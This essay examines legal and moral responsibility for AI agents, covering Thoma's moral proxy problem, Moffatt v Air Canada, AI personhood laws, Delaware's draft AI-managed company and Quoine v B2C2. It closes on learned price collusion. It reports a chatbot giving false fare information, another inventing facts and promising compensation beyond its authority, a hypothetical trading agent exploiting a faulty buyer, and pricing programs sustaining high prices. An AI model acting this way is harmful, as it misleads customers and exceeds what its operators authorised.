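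Even a firm with no side deals has to decide whose point of view its agents should take. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. She assumes that artificial agents are not responsible for what they do and so act as proxies for people. These may be individual users (low-level agents) or people such as designers and regulators who can control many artificial agents at once (high-level agents). She argues that how an artificial agent should choose when there is risk depends on which of these two points of view it takes.

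Suppose a firm runs trading agents for 10,000 users. Each agent can make one bet, with an even chance of gaining $300 or losing $200. The average result is a gain of $50:

0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $200 = $50

A cautious user may still refuse. If her rent is due, losing $200 could hurt her more than gaining $300 would help. Economists call this the decreasing marginal utility of money, and a designer could build it into the agent's goals. Thoma is more interested in pure risk aversion, which is caution beyond this. Someone might value every dollar equally and still prefer to avoid the chance of a loss. Thoma thinks this preference need not be irrational or immoral, but the standard approach to designing artificial agents rules it out because it has them maximise the expected (average) achievement of their goals.

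For the firm, the bet looks much safer. If the results are independent of one another, about 5,000 users will gain a total of $1.5 million and about 5,000 will lose a total of $1 million, for an expected overall gain of $500,000. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is $250 for a single bet and $250 × √10,000, or $25,000, for the total. The overall gain will therefore almost certainly be between $400,000 and $600,000. The users as a group would lose money only if fewer than 4,000 of them won, which is 20 standard deviations below the average and in practice never happens.

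Thoma makes the same point with an example about saving lives. A rescue centre can save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving three. Many people would save the one. But this caution looks unreasonable to a designer setting a policy for a hundred independent emergencies, because always taking the chance saves 150 people on average, and the probability of saving fewer than 100 is under 0.5%.

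In the trading case, though, the agent should follow the user's attitude to risk. It is her money, and someone else's $300 gain does not replace the $200 she has lost. The gain is nearly certain only in the firm's total, while each user still has an even chance of losing. A broker who placed this bet against a client's wishes could hardly defend it by saying that his other clients had done well.

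Thoma's more general argument for the user's point of view is that reasonable people disagree about risk and designers should not impose one answer on all of them. Firms could let users choose a risk setting. Where a firm doesn't know what a user would want, Thoma finds it attractive to adopt the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes. She also stresses that if all 10,000 users refuse the bet, they give up about $500,000 between them, and that a regulator who respects their choice has to accept that.

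The firm could avoid much of this conflict by pooling the results. Each user would then receive about $50, and almost certainly between $40 and $60, which even a cautious person might accept. Repetition can also help. A user whose agent makes 100 such bets has less than a 2% chance of losing money overall, as long as she can afford the losses along the way. A good broker would ask about her plans for the year before deciding whether a bet is too risky for her.

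Both remedies depend on the bets being independent, but AI agents' bets may not be. If all 10,000 agents run on the same model, they may all buy the same share on the same morning and so win or lose together. The firm's argument for boldness would then fail even on its own terms, because the near-certain gain would become an even chance of losing $2 million.

When the bets are independent, the firm cannot know which users will lose, but it knows that about half of them will. If a user chose a bold setting after the firm had explained the odds, nobody is to blame for her $200 loss. The firm still owes her an explanation, which it can give by showing that it followed her choice. If the firm made every agent bold without asking, it had both control and knowledge, and it is to blame for exposing all the users, including the winners, to a risk they had not accepted.

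Thoma thinks cases like this create trouble for the popular view that designers and users share responsibility. It seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a bet that makes sense only from the firm's point of view, and equally unfair to hold designers responsible for a disappointing total when the users wanted caution. This is a good objection to dividing blame for a single decision, but the user and the firm usually make different decisions. The user is responsible for the setting she chose, and the firm for the choices it offered, how clearly it explained them and what its agents do when a user never chooses a setting. Many users never will, so the firm's default will often determine how their agents act.

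### A third status, or a tool with professional standards

The comparison with brokers might show that software has its own status, between moral agent and instrument, or only that people should hold some instruments to professional standards.

American law currently favours the second reading. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law, which describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The article also mentions a compromise view that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as AI agents become more autonomous.

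The clearest candidate for a third status is "law-following AI". As *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes the proposal, AI agents would be legal actors with their own duties, though not legal persons, and would refuse illegal orders even from their principals. These refusals would be valuable, but it is less clear what the law gains by assigning the duty to the software. Since the agent has no money, a court would still have to turn to whoever built or deployed it. The agent's duty would work as a rule about what firms must make their software do.

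*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) reaches the same conclusion more directly. It treats agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" rather than applying it to software as it stands. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) likewise insists that responsibility stays with humans, who decide whether to release agents they cannot predict.

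The *Recommendations* also quote an older proposal that an agent's owner should assume responsibility for everything it does as her surrogate. That would be too harsh as a rule about blame, at least for a user whose shopping agent secretly favoured a seller. The rule is much better suited to the firm that designed the agent to favour that seller.

An AI agent is therefore best understood as an instrument that people should hold to professional standards. Unlike with an ordinary tool, it makes sense to ask whether an AI agent was loyal or exceeded its authority, because it fills gaps in its instructions and deals with other people in someone's name. But if it fails those standards, the firm, rather than the agent, can be at fault. A firm may prefer to give its agent a status of its own so that it can blame the agent, and Air Canada seemed to try something like this with a chatbot on its website.

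## Air Canada's chatbot: can the agent itself be made to answer?

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to its reply, a passenger who had already travelled could get the lower fare by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was false, and the reply linked to a page of the website where the airline explained that it did not accept applications after the trip.

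Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about C$1,640 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still would not pay. Moffatt, without a lawyer, filed a claim with British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot not me*.

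### What the tribunal decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. He saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

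Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that, in effect, the airline was suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this remarkable and replied that the chatbot was just a part of the website. News reports later attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's own reading of the argument. Air Canada's actual argument was broader, since it would also have freed the airline from liability for what its human staff told passengers.

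Rivers awarded $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (By his own method the damages should have been $20 higher, because two of his sums are each out by $10.)

The case was about payment, but the finding of carelessness also bears on blame. Air Canada controlled the chatbot and had the correct rule on its own website, so it should have known that the reply was false. The airline also fell short on answerability. Rivers complained that it did not explain why it was not liable for its representatives, why the linked page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. After an employee had admitted the mistake, people at the airline decided not to pay.

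### What the ruling left open

The technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets that the ruling reveals so little about why Air Canada was careless. The airline gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked. Sookman thinks it might have tried to show that it had trained and tested the chatbot properly, so the false reply was a mistake but not negligent. The airline also didn't file the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so Rivers never had to decide whether an airline can escape liability through its small print. The decision doesn't bind other courts, because it is a small-claims ruling.

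Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the chatbot was not built with AI. If that is right, somebody probably wrote or approved the false sentence, and the case is less like Matthias's learning elevator than its fame suggests. Courts had dealt with ordinary programs before, and Sookman quotes a British Columbia judge in an earlier case: "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question."

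Rivers wrote that Air Canada is responsible for all the information on its website, which sounds like strict liability, but the claim he allowed requires carelessness. This tension would matter for a chatbot that runs on a language model. Suppose an airline tests one on 10,000 questions about fares, corrects every error it finds, and the chatbot still invents a refund for one passenger. Under strict liability the airline pays, but if the passenger has to prove carelessness, she may lose her case and bear a loss of several hundred dollars, although she was careful too.

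It would be fairer for the airline to pay, because it chose the chatbot, saves money on staff, and can spread the cost of rare mistakes over all its tickets. But a court would need a rule other than negligence to reach this result, and *Moffatt* does not supply one.

### What the airline's argument would need

Air Canada's argument, as Rivers understood it, needed the chatbot to be a legal person, able to owe money and be sued. No law in British Columbia made it one. Legal personality has little to do with whether software can be a moral agent without a mind, as Floridi and Sanders believe it can. A company is a legal person because a statute makes it one, and a statute could do the same for a program.

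Making the chatbot a legal person would not have been enough to clear Air Canada. The airline's employees are legal persons, and it still has to pay for their mistakes at work. The chatbot would also have had to be independent of the airline, more like a separate travel agency than a member of staff. It is hard to see how a chatbot answering questions about Air Canada's fares on the airline's own website could look independent to a passenger. Air Canada would also have had to show that it had not been careless itself, for example in choosing the chatbot or failing to check it. And unless the chatbot had money, a ruling against it would have been worth nothing to Moffatt.

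So making the chatbot a legal person would have solved very little for the airline. Legal personhood is more useful where a victim can't find anyone else to sue.

### Electronic persons and arrested ships

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a new legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Parliament also listed compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. None of these requires the robot to be a person. An insurer, for example, can pay a victim under a policy in the owner's name. The Commission never proposed the new status, and by 2020 the Parliament itself had said that AI systems have no legal personality.

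*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* defends a more flexible version. It argues that personality is a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer to solve practical problems and can grant separately. An AI agent might be able to make contracts and suffer penalties without having a vote, and without anyone first deciding whether it is conscious.

Its main precedent is the arrest of ships. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner does not appear in court and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. Similarly, if an agent has outlived its owner and earns enough to pay for its own servers, a court might seize its funds or stop its software from running. The agent would need a stable identity, established through registration with an authority or a cryptographic identifier,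 so that people could find and sue it.

One weakness of the comparison is that a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, while a copy of a bargaining agent may be worth nothing and easy to replace. The developer owns the language model inside it, and whoever runs the agent may be able to start another copy the same afternoon. Arresting the agent could stop further harm but would not compensate anyone. The scheme therefore depends on somebody setting money aside in advance, which nobody is likely to do for an agent with no traceable owner.

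### A company managed by software

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, has worked out in more detail how an AI agent might hold money and pay for its mistakes. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft bill that would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. The company would be the legal person, and an AI agent would manage it. No one had introduced the bill in the legislature when Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) described the plan on 19 November. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor in October asking for documents about the plan.

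To register an AIC, an existing Delaware company first applies to a committee chaired by the Secretary of State. It must describe the risks to customers and the public, and swear that it can shut the agent down. If the committee approves, the applicant sets up the AIC, becomes its only owner and receives a registration number. It then has up to 24 months to test its business. Before dealing with a customer, the AIC must disclose the owner's name, the registration number, the date the test should end and the fact that special liability rules protect the owner. The draft's definitions allow the AIC to deal only with organisations, so a bereaved passenger could not be one of its customers.

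The owner must also put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". The AIC has to be able to pay its debts as they fall due, and it has to pass two numerical tests, in which the Secretary of State sets the minimum capital:

assets > liabilities + minimum capital

cash ≥ minimum capital

Under the draft, the law would presume that the AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. A customer would therefore not have to prove what happened inside a language model. These presumptions make it easier to hold the company liable without requiring anyone to believe that the agent has a mind.

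Suppose an AIC sells air tickets to small firms. The minimum capital is $50,000, and the AIC has $100,000 in cash and no debts, so it passes both tests. Its agent then promises 1,000 customers a refund of $650 each, which no airline will honour. The AIC owes them $650,000 in total. If they can claim only against the AIC's own money, each gets about $100.

It is unclear whether the customers can get the rest from the owner. One section of the draft protects the owner from claims based on the AIC's acts if the AIC had adequate capital when it acted, as this one did. Another section requires the owner to add whatever capital is needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. With debts of $650,000, the AIC would need more than $700,000 in assets to pass the first test again, so the owner would have to add over $600,000. On a literal reading of the second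 section, every customer would be paid in full and the owner would have very little protection. If a court instead gave priority to the section that protects the owner, the customers would lose about 85% of their money.

The owner is liable in any case if it used the AIC for fraud, or if it knew or should have known that it was using the AIC for illegal conduct or letting it do business outside its stated purpose. But the owner may itself be a limited company. Although it must prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, it could run out of money later, and its duty to add more would then be worth little.

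A customer may also find it hard to bring a claim. Disputes about an AIC's transactions would have to go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, and few firms would sue there over $650. Moffatt, by contrast, paid a $125 fee and won on written evidence. The draft requires the owner to keep records for at least two years after the test, which would help a customer who did sue, but the public could not obtain the records the owner gives to regulators.

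### Owners behind an empty shell

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known objection to electronic persons in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that the law could make a machine a legal person, but think it should not. People could use such machines to protect themselves from liability, and victims could be left with a claim against something that has no money and that no punishment can deter.

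In 2026, critics used the term "responsibility laundering" for a similar manoeuvre, in which a firm passes its decision through software and nobody seems responsible for the resulting harm. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) describe companies run only by machines as a step on a slippery slope towards humans losing power. They want a natural person to control every AI system. They also want AI systems to be registered and their decisions to be readable in court, so that nobody can use them to avoid liability.

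An owner can still be to blame for its own choices when a statute moves its debt to a company. If the owner of the ticket company knew that the company's agent sometimes invented refunds, and that customers could lose far more in a bad week than the company had, the owner is to blame for running the business that way.

Defenders can reply that limited companies already work like this. An investor in an ordinary company usually loses no more than she put in, however much its creditors lose, and most countries accept this because it encourages people to invest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, point out that the modern corporation was also controversial at first. They argue that an AIC gives victims a definite entity to claim damages from, and that such businesses will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if they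 have no lawful home in the United States. Both authors have a stake in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would chair the committee.

The comparison with companies is a good answer to those who object to any protection for owners. A supplier who knows that a company has limited liability can ask for payment in advance or a personal guarantee, and the AIC's disclosures would let its customers do the same. The disclosures would not help people who never chose to deal with the AIC, such as a rival whose products its agent falsely describes as dangerous. The point about moving offshore is weaker, because an operator who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to apply to a committee in Delaware.

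Ordinary companies also have human directors. A director who lies to a customer may be personally liable, and courts can ban directors or send them to prison. An AIC would keep the owner's protection but replace the directors with software, which can't be punished in these ways. The draft makes up for some of this by letting other laws hold the owner liable for its own conduct, which might include setting up the agent carelessly, and by making the owner run the business whenever the AIC has no agent.

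For firms like Air Canada, giving the agent legal personality is either unnecessary or harmful. If the owner must always cover what the agent owes, victims are no better off than if they sued the owner directly, and if the owner doesn't have to, victims bear whatever the agent can't pay. The case for legal personality is better when an agent has no owner, but a scheme that requires the owner to apply can't cover those agents.

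### Laws against blaming the machine

California has ruled out the defence that Rivers thought Air Canada was making. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

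This was a precaution. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for senators, acknowledges that no defendant is known to have succeeded with this defence. It cites *Moffatt* as an attempt, using the version in which the airline itself says "separate legal entity". The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, worried that courts might read the bill as banning any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text confirms that defendants may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was at fault.

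In California, the manufacturer of Matthias's elevator could not defend itself by saying that the elevator had taught itself to ignore the 34th floor. Under these exceptions, it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen this, which is much of what Matthias meant. A firm that runs a shopping agent could also blame the developer of its language model. The law stops people from blaming the machine, but it does not create strict liability or decide which of the people and firms involved should pay.

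Other states have denied AI legal personality, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* explains that the Idaho and Utah laws prevent government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page *HB 849* (2025), clarifies that a "person" in the state's code does not include AI, an algorithm, a program, computer hardware or any type of machine.

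Several similar bills have not become law. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it seems to have gone no further. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) quoted the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, as hoping to bring back some of his ideas. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personality. That bill was still pending in June, as were others in South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. In September a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, proposed a law under which AI could be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

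The Regulatory Review objects that none of the bans expires or requires legislators to look at the science again, although researchers disagree about whether future AI systems could be conscious. It suggests that each ban lapse after ten years unless the legislature renews it. That would be sensible for laws that make claims about consciousness. But a legislature that only wants to stop companies from shifting liability onto software doesn't need to make such claims, because it can refuse an agent legal personality on the ground that the agent couldn't pay. The Nonhuman Rights Project has also challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June.

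The bans may also not cover the arrangement that Delaware is considering. In an AIC the company is the legal person, and a law that denies personality to software does not obviously apply to a company that software manages. The Delaware draft goes slightly further by defining "person" to include an AI agent when it acts as manager. A Tennessee firm that bought tickets from an AIC might therefore still face an owner with limited liability, regardless of Tennessee's law on AI personality.

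These laws also don't settle what the people behind a program have to know before a court can hold its conduct against them. The outcome of *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore dispute over trades that programs had made with each other, depended on the answer to that question.

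## Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns 13 trades that computer programs made on 19 April 2017, after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. Quoine ran the exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. It used a program that read prices from other exchanges. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but, through an oversight, did not update the program. The program could no longer read those prices, so it stopped posting offers to trade bitcoin and ether. Over the next six days the old offers ran low.

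Two customers, the firm Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. With so few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price was 10 bitcoins for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. The offer came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on the 20 best offers on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had set the 10-bitcoin price as a fallback in case there were too few.

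B2C2's program sold 309.2518 ether at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoins each, about 250 times the market rate, and received roughly 3,092.5 bitcoins. At the market rate it would have received:

309.2518 × 0.04 ≈ 12.4 bitcoins

Pulsar and Tomita did not have 3,092.5 bitcoins, so their balances went below zero. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but had not given users enough notice to make the warning part of the contract.

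### A mistake nobody was there to notice

Courts usually hold people to their bargains, even very bad ones, but unilateral mistake is an exception. Suppose a wholesaler means to offer bicycles at $900 each but types $9, and a buyer notices the error and accepts at once. In Singapore, there is no contract if the buyer actually knew of the mistake. If she didn't know but should have, a court can still set the contract aside, provided she also behaved unconscionably, for example by sharp practice.

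Quoine argued that Pulsar and Tomita had made such a mistake, since they believed they were buying at close to the market price. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. If only knowledge when the contract was made counted, a firm that traded through a program could never know of a mistake and could keep every windfall. The commentators Low and Mik, whom the court quotes, thought this could not be right.

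Quoine suggested asking what the parties would have known if they had met on a trading floor just before the trades. The majority called this "wholly artificial". The parties had chosen to trade through programs, without keeping any right to review a deal first.

### The majority: look to the programmer

The four judges in the majority looked instead at what Boonen knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so they could trace its offers back to the person who wrote the rule. They asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he set it to exploit such a mistake. Anything he learned before the trades would also count, so a programmer who discovers that an exchange is faulty and leaves his program running to profit from it cannot defend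 himself by saying he wrote it innocently.

Boonen had first chosen a very high fallback price, then lowered it to 50 bitcoins and finally to 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the program running when it had no offers to read, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He knew somebody might accept the price but thought it unlikely, and he had not considered in any detail how it could happen. The judge found this opportunistic but not sinister. The majority agreed, saying Boonen would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" that began with Quoine's broken program. B2C2 won its contract claim, with the damages still to be assessed.

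The majority also rejected most of Quoine's argument for a narrower reason. In its view, Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work, but they were not mistaken about a term of the contracts, because the programs had arrived at the price exactly as designed. The majority discussed Boonen's knowledge in case this reason was not enough.

The method also suits assigning blame. In the bicycle sale, the seller could be blamed only because of her own earlier acts. Boonen's earlier act was writing the rule, which gave him control over the price, so the remaining question was what he knew.

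But the majority set a high standard for that knowledge. Boonen could have believed that nearly every buyer at 10 bitcoins would be making a mistake and still not have met it, because the test requires a belief that only a mistaken buyer would accept the offer. On Fischer's view of blame, a more general belief that someone would probably trade at that price by mistake might be enough. The trial judge, who applied essentially the same test, called this the part of the case he found "most troubling".

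### Lord Mance: look at the trades

Lord Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and proposed asking what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, given the state of the market. There was direct evidence in Boonen's email to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, which had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance thought it wrong to enforce a deal that both sides recognised as an error as soon as they saw it.

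He did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter, because the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten a cable. It could still count against Quoine, but not enough to justify a loss of perhaps millions of dollars and an equal windfall for B2C2.

The majority read the email as a sign of innocence, since a man who had planned to profit from a breakdown would hardly have reacted that way. Both readings can be right because they concern different acts. Boonen did not know that a mistake would occur when he wrote the fallback price, but B2C2's people knew what had happened when they insisted on keeping the bitcoins, and they could have agreed to the reversal. They had both control and knowledge at that point, so if keeping the bitcoins was wrong, there is no responsibility gap. Mance thought that keeping an obviously mistaken benefit can be as unconscionable as helping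 to cause the mistake.

Mance's solution seems fairer on these facts, although the majority's gives traders more certainty. B2C2 had a reasonable objection to reversal, since traders rely on completed orders and its program had already sold almost a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. But Mance would have taken care to protect anyone who had bought those bitcoins in good faith, and nobody had argued that the sales ruled out a reversal.

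Quoine is the clearest candidate for blame over the trades themselves. It forgot to update its program, and nobody there corrected the problem for six days. Pulsar and Tomita took a risk by trading with borrowed ether, but they had no control over Quoine's passwords.

### An agent whose offer no one wrote

Suppose B2C2 had instead used an AI agent built on a language model and told it to sell ether for as much as it could. The other offers disappear, a buyer seems willing to pay anything, and the agent asks for 10 bitcoins per ether. Nobody at B2C2 chose that number or any rule that produces it, so there is no point in asking why a programmer set it.

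The knowledge condition fails here, at least for this particular offer, but the control condition may still hold. B2C2 could still decide whether to let the agent trade, and it could use ordinary software to block any sale at more than twice the price on other exchanges. As with Matthias's elevators, setting such a limit does not require predicting what the machine will do.

The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on unilateral mistake in Singapore, examines whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract with no human involved.

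The majority's method works when a person wrote the program's rule, whether or not the rule includes some chance, so determinism is not quite the right test. Boonen could have had his program pick a fallback price at random between 9 and 11 bitcoins. The program would not have been deterministic, but he would have known almost as much about its offers as he did about the real ones. If the software around a language model always takes the most likely next fragment of text, the same input should always produce the same output, but nobody wrote the rule behind that output.

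If courts applied the majority's test strictly to a learning agent, a firm could keep a windfall because nobody there had ever thought about the offer that produced it. Firms would be safer the less they found out about their agents. The court's own reasoning suggests a remedy, since it held that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not the precise one. A court could ask whether the firm knew, or should have known, that its agent tends to exploit buyers whose systems have broken down. A firm that had never tested for this would then have trouble using its lack of knowledge as a defence.

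A language model selling for a firm might also write, before naming its price, that the buyer's system appears to be faulty and that it should therefore ask for a higher price. Under the Delaware draft on companies managed by AI, the company would be presumed to know this. Elsewhere, a court would have to decide whether a line in a log that nobody read counts as the firm's knowledge. It would be odd to blame an employee for knowing something she had never read, but a manager might be to blame for arranging things so that nobody would read it.

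Mance's test avoids these difficulties because it works the same way whether a person wrote the price or a model generated it. It is less useful for smaller errors. Any trader would recognise a price 250 times too high as a malfunction, but may think an agent that pays 30% too much has just bargained badly.

### Bound by a deal, but not to blame for it

Nobody in *Quoine* won by arguing that programs cannot make contracts, a point that US legislatures had dealt with long before. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under section 14 of the Act, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*). The Act's drafters regarded such a program as a tool and found the intention a contract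 requires in how people program and use it.

Seng and Tan (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* that this makes it unnecessary to treat software as a legal agent. A child whose parent lets her shop online can bind the parent to a purchase, but the computer she uses is not the parent's agent, because it is not a person.

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to use in their own legislation. It covers both AI systems and programs that follow fixed rules. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the accompanying guide that a system's actions are attributed under whatever procedure the parties have agreed. If they have not agreed on one, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to perform them. That person cannot avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

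Without such a rule, a principal could keep the good deals her agent made and disown the bad ones by saying she had never read them, so few people would want to trade with her agent. This is a good reason to bind her, but it doesn't show that she did anything wrong. Section 14 applies even when nobody knew about the deal, whereas blame requires that somebody knew or should have known. For example, Pulsar was bound by trades it had never seen, even though the fault was Quoine's.

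UNCITRAL's guide also separates these questions, treating attribution as a first step that settles neither liability nor what anyone knew. The drafters considered a rule on state of mind that might have taken into account how people had programmed a system and the circumstances in which they deployed it. They dropped the rule and left the matter to judges, so the model law does not resolve the disagreement between Mance and the majority.

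An optional article comes close to choosing. It stops a party from relying on what the other side's system did if two conditions hold:

1. The other side could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The party relying on it knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the other side did not expect it.

Pulsar could probably meet the first condition, if the purchases count as its own. The second depends on what B2C2 should have known. B2C2 loses, as Mance wanted, if a court imagines a reasonable trader who can see the trades, but it may win if the court imagines a firm with nobody watching. The parties can also agree to exclude the article, and Quoine's term about irreversible orders might have done so.

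Rules on forming a contract do not always protect a counterparty when an agent later breaks the contract. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, writes that under German law a firm may owe nothing for a breach caused by its software agent if the firm can show that it did not itself violate an obligation. The counterparty then bears the loss. UNCITRAL's model law addresses this problem with an article that prevents a party from avoiding the consequences of breaking a rule or a contract solely because it used an automated system.

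A recent Chinese case tested whether a chatbot's promise binds its developer. Sixth Tone reports that in June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he showed that this was false, it offered to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court dismissed the claim, holding that the AI was not a legal subject that could express a binding intention, and that the developer had not authorised it to do so on the company's behalf. Neither side appealed, and the ruling is final, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

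The court's first reason, that software is not a person, does not justify the result on its own, because Section 14 and UNCITRAL's model law rest on the same idea and treat it as a reason to bind whoever uses the software. The second reason is stronger. Liang's chatbot was meant to provide information, and a promise to pay for its errors was far outside that purpose. Air Canada's chatbot, by contrast, was answering questions about the airline's own fares. A firm that puts an agent on a market to make offers has authorised it to make deals, so the firm could not rely on the Hangzhou court's second reason to disown an ordinary sale.

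## Pricing software: higher prices that no one agreed on

An absurd price like the one in *Quoine* is easy to spot, but buyers may never notice a price that is 20% too high, especially if every seller charges it. Firms that agree on such a price are running a cartel, which competition law forbids. Pricing programs can sometimes reach similarly high prices without any agreement, because each program learns that cutting its price starts a price war.

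### Why neither program cuts its price

Suppose two shops sell similar headphones, and each earns $1,000 a day at a price of $80. If one cuts its price to $75, it wins customers from the other and earns $1,300 that day. The other shop then cuts its price too, and both earn only $800 a day for the next five days, until prices are back at $80. The first shop gained $300 on the day of the cut and lost $1,000 over the next five. If a program sets the shop's prices, tries such cuts and keeps track of the profits, it will stop making them. If the other shop's program learns the same thing, both prices stay at $80, even though the owners have never spoken and neither told her software to keep prices up.

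Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that quite simple programs can learn this in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of estimates. For every pair of prices the two firms might have charged in the last period, the table held an estimate of the long-run profit from each of 15 prices the program could charge next. That makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. In the main experiment, the program updated one entry after each period:

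new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best estimate for next period)

The last term accounts for price wars. A price cut may bring a good profit today, but if all the estimates for the next period are low, the estimate for cutting the price falls too. At first the programs chose prices at random, then gradually came to choose whichever price had the highest estimate.

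Calvano and colleagues compared the firms' profits with two benchmarks. Competitive profit is what the firms earn if each sets its best price for the current period. Monopoly profit is what they earn if they set prices as a single firm would.

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If competitive profit is $100, monopoly profit is $150 and actual profit is $140, the profit gain is 80%, because firms earn $40 of the possible extra $50. With two firms, the average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. In the main experiment, the average gain was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

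High prices alone do not prove collusion, since badly trained programs might overcharge by mistake. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In a typical case, both programs had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1. However large the cut, the other program lowered its own price by about 13%, to 1.54, and prices usually recovered after five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers made the programs give little weight to future profits, the profit gain fell to 16%, and programs with no memory of past prices also gained little. These results are good evidence that the threat of a price war kept prices up.

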